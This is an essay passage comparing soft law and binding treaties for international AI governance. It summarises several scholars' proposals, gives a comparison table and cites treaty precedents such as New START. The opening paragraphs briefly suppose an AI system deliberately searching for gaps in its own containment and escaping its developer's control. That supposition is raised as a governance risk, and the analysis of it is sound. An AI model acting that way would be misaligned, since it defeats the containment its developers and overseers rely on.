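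Biology offers a partial precedent for governing technologies that act without instructions. A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory spreads on its own, and a gene drive is designed to spread, so biosafety rules require containment before work begins, whatever the scientist intends. The comparison fails when an AI system can deliberately look for gaps in its own containment, which a virus cannot do. The fact that containment held for one model may therefore be weak evidence that it will hold for a more capable one.

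A pledge to stop training stronger models would also remove only part of the risk. Gan distinguishes the risk of training a more capable model, which ends when development pauses, from the risk of keeping existing models in use, which continues every month. In Gan's model, the risk from existing models falls during a pause only because safety research continues.

Voluntary cooperation may, though, work better in one respect against loss of control than against rivalry. A system that escapes its developer's control threatens the developer too, much as space debris threatens the satellites of whoever created it. Competitors therefore have some reason to share what went wrong and how they contained it, even without a legal duty, unless this would reveal too much about their own models.

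### What different scholars would leave to soft law

Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, give the most detailed account of soft law's role. They propose five components for governing AI internationally: a technical organisation that tracks which rules and standards are gaining acceptance, a body with limited enforcement powers, tools for certifying that organisations meet standards, technology for auditing AI systems, and a Global AI Observatory to inform policymakers. Only the enforcement body would need a treaty. They would prefer a treaty but think governments cannot wait for one. The UN's scientific panel on AI has since taken on part of the work they proposed for the observatory.

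Johnson and Bowman go further in the same direction, favouring flexible partnerships between companies, governments and civil society over treaties, at least for the near term. In their best example, regulators and industry associations from Japan, the United States and Europe founded a council on drug testing in 1990 that brought national requirements closer together. The precedent is favourable because drug companies gain from common rules, which let them reach each market faster. It is less informative about a rule that would stop a company from building its next product. Johnson and Bowman were also writing in 2021, and the harms they had in mind were mainly biased algorithms and job losses.

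Villalobos and Maas favour a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties first and leaves the details to later protocols. The usual weakness of this design is that the protocols arrive late or never. They therefore propose a hybrid with detailed obligations and immediate verification wherever states already agree. The treaty would list the protocols still to come, perhaps with deadlines, and could make market access depend on compliance. They rely on non-binding UN resolutions to show where states agree, but do not assign soft law a separate task.

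Wasil and colleagues expect that any international AI agreement will probably need effective verification because of AI's strategic value. Their position implies that voluntary work can define risks and develop standards but should not be used for promises of restraint. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly argue that professional norms and standards can work well when everyone gains from following the same rule, but that norms need rewards and sanctions when each actor gains by departing from it. They would leave publication norms, auditing practices and modest advances such as better facial recognition to professionals and companies, but not technology that could shift the balance of power.

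| Authors | What they think needs binding force | What soft law could do |
|---|---|---|
| Wallach and colleagues | A body with limited enforcement powers | Dialogue, research on risks, standards, certification, the observatory |
| Johnson and Bowman | Little in the near term | Most international coordination |
| Villalobos and Maas | Detailed duties where states already agree, general duties elsewhere | Show where states agree |
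| Wasil and colleagues | Agreements that limit strategically valuable AI | Define risks, develop voluntary standards |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Limits on AI with military or great economic value | Publication norms, auditing, modest advances |

All of them would use soft law to gather information and develop standards. They disagree mainly about restraint, meaning a promise not to build or release something profitable or powerful. The objections based on speed, rivalry and severity are all strongest when soft law is used for restraint, and Johnson and Bowman say the least about that use.

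### Binding agreements face the same obstacles

These differences would count more strongly against soft law if hard law clearly overcame them. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, so a treaty on frontier AI would have to be the first. They think it is too soon to tell whether the most feasible approach is to limit the spread of advanced AI, to verify restrictions on its development, or to give a single international body a monopoly on it.

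Existing treaties also have gaps where AI matters most. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, but Villalobos and Maas point out that it has exceptions for private actors, national security and work done before deployment. A company's training of a frontier model could fall under at least two of these exceptions.

Even a treaty with thorough inspections can lose them. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia halted inspections under New START, the successor to the earlier nuclear treaties, in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. Russia and the United States then said they would keep to the treaty's numerical limits, but without inspections neither could easily confirm the other's compliance.
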